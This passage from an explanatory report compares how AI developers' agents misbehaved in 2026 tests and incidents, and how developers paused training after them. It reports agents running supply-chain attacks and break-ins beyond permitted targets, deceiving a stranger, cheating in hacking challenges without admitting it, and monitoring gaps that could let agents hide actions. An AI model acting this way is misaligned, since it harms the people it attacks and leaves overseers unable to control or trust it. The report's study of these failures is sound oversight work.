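The incident weakens one part of Anthropic's defence. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude had wrongly been told it was offline, but AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, which makes deceiving a stranger harder to excuse. However, AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### What other tests add

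AISI followed up with a safer test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An AI system simulated the whole network, so no attack could reach anyone. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder plants harmful code in software that others will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed one outside the permitted targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. The article does not give the number of runs.

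All three models come from OpenAI, so the test can't compare developers. It does show how much one company's models can differ, since the rate rose from zero to almost a third within one product line. Anyone who had judged Astra by GPT-5.5 would have been badly wrong. The filters were again off, and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It did better than its predecessors in one respect, because it often asked for permission and they never did. But when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

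OpenAI's own tests seem to contradict AISI's. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from its internal work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has a reason to publish good news about a new product, but both results could be right, because attacking someone rarely helps a model complete a programming task but can help it complete a hard hacking challenge.

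A model can also overstep less often than an older one and still do more damage, if its attempts succeed more often. As an invented example, suppose an older model oversteps in 2% of difficult tasks and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while a newer one oversteps in 1% and succeeds in 50%. The newer model oversteps half as often, but its overstepping succeeds in 0.5% of difficult tasks, up from 0.2%.

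AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models were assigned to attack the network, so breaking in was not misbehaviour. But a model this capable could do much more harm than GPT-5.6 Sol if it ever strayed from its assigned task.

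Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the two Astra models as far more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But AISI had tested Claude in April on a smaller, weakly defended network, so the comparison can't separate differences between the companies from differences between the tests and eight months of progress. Comparisons between developers often have this problem, because new models appear every few weeks and testers keep having to build harder tests.

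Some misbehaviour is common to every developer that testers have examined. AISI has also looked for cheating in its hacking challenges, defining cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI reports that every model it tested for this tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. But in Gray Swan's December ratings, developers' models differed widely in how often they exploited loopholes.

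Gray Swan's comparison is the best evidence here that models from different developers behave differently, because it tests them all on the same benchmarks. But it covers only particular models and tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely exploited loopholes in those tests, yet a different OpenAI model had caused the most serious break-in of the year while looking for a way to cheat on a test.

### Pauses and withheld models

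After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to train models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage, according to an update from the company (OpenAI, 2026). The company says its new security requirements have been very costly and have delayed its research (OpenAI).

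The new precautions soon failed. In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. That month, according to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister also confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics website and opened files that weren't public.

OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to escape from its test systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which gave access to the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce the resumption until 23 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily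 use while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would detect.

The day before that announcement, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

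OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a training pause, because the company gave up a product it could have sold. But the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by December.

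Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of trouble. It then paused some training and reorganised its safety work, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The pause covered higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model from its Muse family over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

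These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept delay after their own failures, but not which developer is the most careful. OpenAI's pauses are the best documented, but it also had the most serious known incident and the most to repair. A company that paused for two weeks after a break-in may be more careful than one that carried on, or less careful than one that prevented the break-in. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

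### Why the more open developer can look worse

The public sees only the incidents that someone finds and then discloses:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share found × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year, finds 9 and discloses all 9. Another has 40, finds 8 and discloses 2. The second has had four times as many incidents, but newspapers will describe the first as the one with a safety problem. This reporting bias makes the developers that search hardest look less safe.

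None of the organisations in Anthropic's three original cases had complained, so if Anthropic hadn't gone back through its records, its public total in July would have been zero. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about "incidents of unauthorised activity" by its agents, The Straits Times reported. That number depends partly on how much went wrong at OpenAI and partly on how widely the company searched after July, and outsiders can't separate the two. The incidents could also range from a stray request to a break-in.

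None of the incidents that AISI cited in September involved xAI. The company's agents may have behaved well, it may have run fewer risky tests, or nobody may have checked its records. Its silence on the subject is therefore weak evidence of safety. The same caution applied to Google until October, when an outsider's experiment and an alert website owner revealed a case involving its model.

Disclosure can also serve a developer's interests. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hugging Face reported its break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. But developers choose how to describe their failures. In their reports, Anthropic emphasised that its newest model had stopped by itself, and OpenAI how well its current monitoring would have worked if it had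 been running.

Outside reviewers can reduce both problems if they choose which records to examine. Anthropic was arranging for METR to see all the transcripts from its July review, though it could publish only a redacted one itself. Even with honest reporting, a fair comparison would need the number of runs, the safeguards in force and the same definition of an incident at each company. Anthropic published how many runs it had searched, but the figure of 100 organisations at OpenAI came without a number of runs, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 23,500.
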